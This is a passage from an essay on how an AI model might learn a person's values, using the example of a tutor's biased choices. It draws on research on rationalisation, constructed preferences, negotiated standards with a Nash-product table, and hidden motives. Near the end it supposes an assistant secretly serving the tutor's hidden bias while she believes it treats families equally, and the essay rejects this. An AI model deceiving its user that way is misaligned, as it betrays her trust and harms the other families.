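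Other researchers dispute more of the theory. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) warns that invented beliefs introduce errors into the picture of the world people use for planning. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs *less* accurate. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how strong the evidence is.

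A machine can still use the reasons people give if it treats them as guesses to check. If the tutor says that families outside her ethnic group cancel more often, the assistant can count the cancellations. If it finds no difference, she has a good reason to drop the belief. If pupils from her own group do stay longer, the assistant can look for the cause. Perhaps they live nearer, in which case it should consider distance and ignore ethnicity. The assistant can't check a desire this way, but it can tell her which of the beliefs behind the desire were false and ask again what she wants.

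Her dismay also makes this kind of rationalisation an unlikely explanation for her answer. Cushman describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People came to like the place they thought they had chosen. If the tutor were rationalising like this, she would have concluded that she prefers teaching children from her own group. Instead, she rejected what she had done. She may still have answered that way because she wanted to look good.

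Cushman's argument does show what is wrong with reflection that simply overrules behaviour. Huck could have noticed that he had lied to protect Jim and concluded that Jim's freedom mattered more than the rule he had been taught. People who reflect well treat their own conduct as evidence of what they value, but not as conclusive evidence.

### If there are no fixed values to find

So far we have assumed that the tutor already has values and that the difficulty is finding them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people instead construct their preferences when they need them. In their model, the tutor first judges a request by several values, such as how much the child needs help and how fair helping would be to others. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can before deciding. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy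 and security in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor consider them equal.

On a more radical view, people have no stable values even at the first stage. Calling the tutor fair-minded would usefully summarise the tutor's behaviour without identifying anything that causes it, just as calling a town rainy summarises its weather without explaining why it rains on a particular day. Someone who has never thought about whether she prefers tea or coffee may form a preference only when a waiter asks, and she might have formed another if asked a different question.

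This view gets some support from how much people's conduct depends on circumstances. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson studied theology students who passed a man in apparent distress on their way to give a talk. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with about 10% of those in a great hurry. Anyone inferring from this behaviour how much the students valued helping would get very different answers depending on how rushed the students were.

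But the students may have cared all along about both helping and not keeping an audience waiting, and the hurry may have changed which concern they acted on. The Swedes who defended reversed answers about email surveillance likewise seemed to value both privacy and safety. Some preferences, such as not wanting to be injured for no reason, hardly vary. It is therefore much more plausible that people lack fixed weights for their concerns than that they lack fixed concerns.

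Unstable weights cause problems for every attempt to find out what a person really wants. The tutor may settle on strict equality if she first reads about discrimination in schools, but decide that she owes families from her own community something extra if she first meets one that is struggling. Even if she learned about both and reasoned equally well in either order, she could reach different conclusions, so there would be no single answer to what she would want if she knew more.

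The assistant also can't ask the tutor what she values without some risk of influencing her answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can change their values deliberately, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. The tutor's dismay may likewise be a decision to become fairer rather than a discovery that she always was. Helping her with that seems fine, while pushing her towards values that are easier to satisfy does not. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

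A learner should record how each question was worded and what the person had just seen, as well as her answer. It should record the concerns she mentions separately from her final choice, because the concerns are more likely to be the same next month. It should also record when she can't rank two options, since forcing every answer into a single number would turn her uncertainty into a preference.

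### Following a rule that people could agree on

What the assistant learns also affects the families who write to the tutor. They are owed fair treatment whether or not her dismay is sincere.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road whatever its passenger prefers. An assistant to one person should respect her values, admit when it is unsure of them, and leave hard choices to her. It should also respect other people, so it might try to talk her out of acting in anger and refuse to harm anyone directly. An assistant that answers requests for lessons could follow a rule that equally suitable families get equal chances.

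The practical attraction of this proposal is that people who disagree about almost everything can often agree on a rule for a particular job. The rule also protects the families if the tutor changes her mind. If she decided after a month's thought that she was happy to favour her own group, an assistant that served only her reflective judgement would have to help her do it.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest a way to measure how good an agreement is. They multiply together the amounts that each party gains compared with having no agreement, a formula known as the Nash product. Suppose the gains for the tutor and the two groups of families are as follows:

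| Policy | Tutor | Families from her group | Other families | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour her own group | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal chances | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Adding the gains would favour the biased policy, but multiplying them favours equal chances, because one party's very small gain under the biased policy makes the product small.

Working out the best agreement takes time and money, so Levine and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from the product of people's gains. If the assistant simulated a negotiation over every request, it might find a policy with a product of 28 and a penalty of 3, which leaves 25. A fixed rule of equal chances might have a product of 27 and a penalty of only 0.5, which leaves 26.5, so the assistant should use the rule. It is hard to see how anyone would express computing time in the same units as the product. But the general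 advice is sensible. The assistant should use rules for routine cases, simulate a negotiation when the rules fit badly, and bring real people together when a case is new and affects many of them.

These methods require different data. For a real negotiation, the designer has to find the people affected, including families who gave up writing and so no longer appear in the tutor's records. The wording of the questions matters too. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories. That answer doesn't show whether they think chatbots should be allowed to do this, and it leaves out the writers. Counting everyone equally can also fail if most people are insensitive to a harm they never suffer, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those whom the harm affects most.

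To simulate a negotiation, the assistant needs a model of what each party wants. It would have to use the families' behaviour or their reflections to infer what they stand to gain, and it would face the same difficulties as it did with the tutor. Only a rule that someone has already settled avoids this problem.

Agreements can also reflect an unfair starting point. If the other families have no other tutor, even one inconvenient hour a month counts as a large gain for them, so a policy that gives them little else may satisfy the formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may need more than mutual benefit to be fair, and favour standards that designers can justify to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

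Sometimes no agreement is possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this matters little when a system hardly affects outsiders, since each person can have an assistant that follows her own goals. The woman with the crisps doesn't need to negotiate with anybody about her snacks, so her assistant can go by what she endorses. For systems that could seriously harm others, they hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, but they give no argument for expecting this.

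For the tutor, the rule of equal chances agrees with her own considered judgement, so the assistant has two independent reasons to ignore ethnicity.

### Ideals that are partly for show

Simler and Hanson's account of hidden motives gives a reason to hesitate before acting on people's stated ideals. If people state those ideals partly to impress others, an assistant that takes the ideals literally may deprive people of what their behaviour was meant to gain. Suppose a man says he gives to charity purely to help, and his assistant starts sending the money anonymously to the most effective charity it can find. He can hardly object, given what he said, but he may miss seeing his name on the hospital wall and end up giving less.

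Altay and Mercier (2020) support part of this in their reply to Cushman. They argue that the data don't show that rationalisations improve people's reasoning or decisions. In their view, people use rationalisations to manage their reputations, and these rationalisations affect behaviour because others hold people to account.

If they are right, the tutor's statement may have been an attempt to look fair, even to a piece of software. Her old choices may also have given her things she valued, such as parents from her own group who stayed to chat in her first language, invited her to weddings and recommended her to their friends. An assistant that treats all requests equally will leave her with less of this, and she may not feel able to say why she enjoys her work less.

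But accountability is also a reason not to ignore stated ideals. If someone tells her friends that she treats all families alike, they can hold her to it. Even if she said it to look good, she now has a reason to live up to it, so the ideal can become part of what she wants.

Secretly serving the hidden motive would be worse. The assistant would go on favouring her own group while she told everyone, and perhaps believed, that it didn't. It would be deceiving her on the basis of a guess, since almost any record of behaviour fits some selfish motive. If the guess was wrong, the other families would be harmed. Suspicion about her motives is a reason to look for what she might lose, but it doesn't justify disregarding what she says.

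To find out, the assistant could compare the choices she makes in private with those she knows others will hear about. It could also treat requests equally for two months and watch what changes. If she starts overriding it whenever a familiar name comes up, it should show her that too and ask what she misses. She would probably find it easier to say she misses talking to the parents than to admit to a bias. The assistant could then give those families the last lesson of the evening, when there is time for tea, without turning anyone else away.
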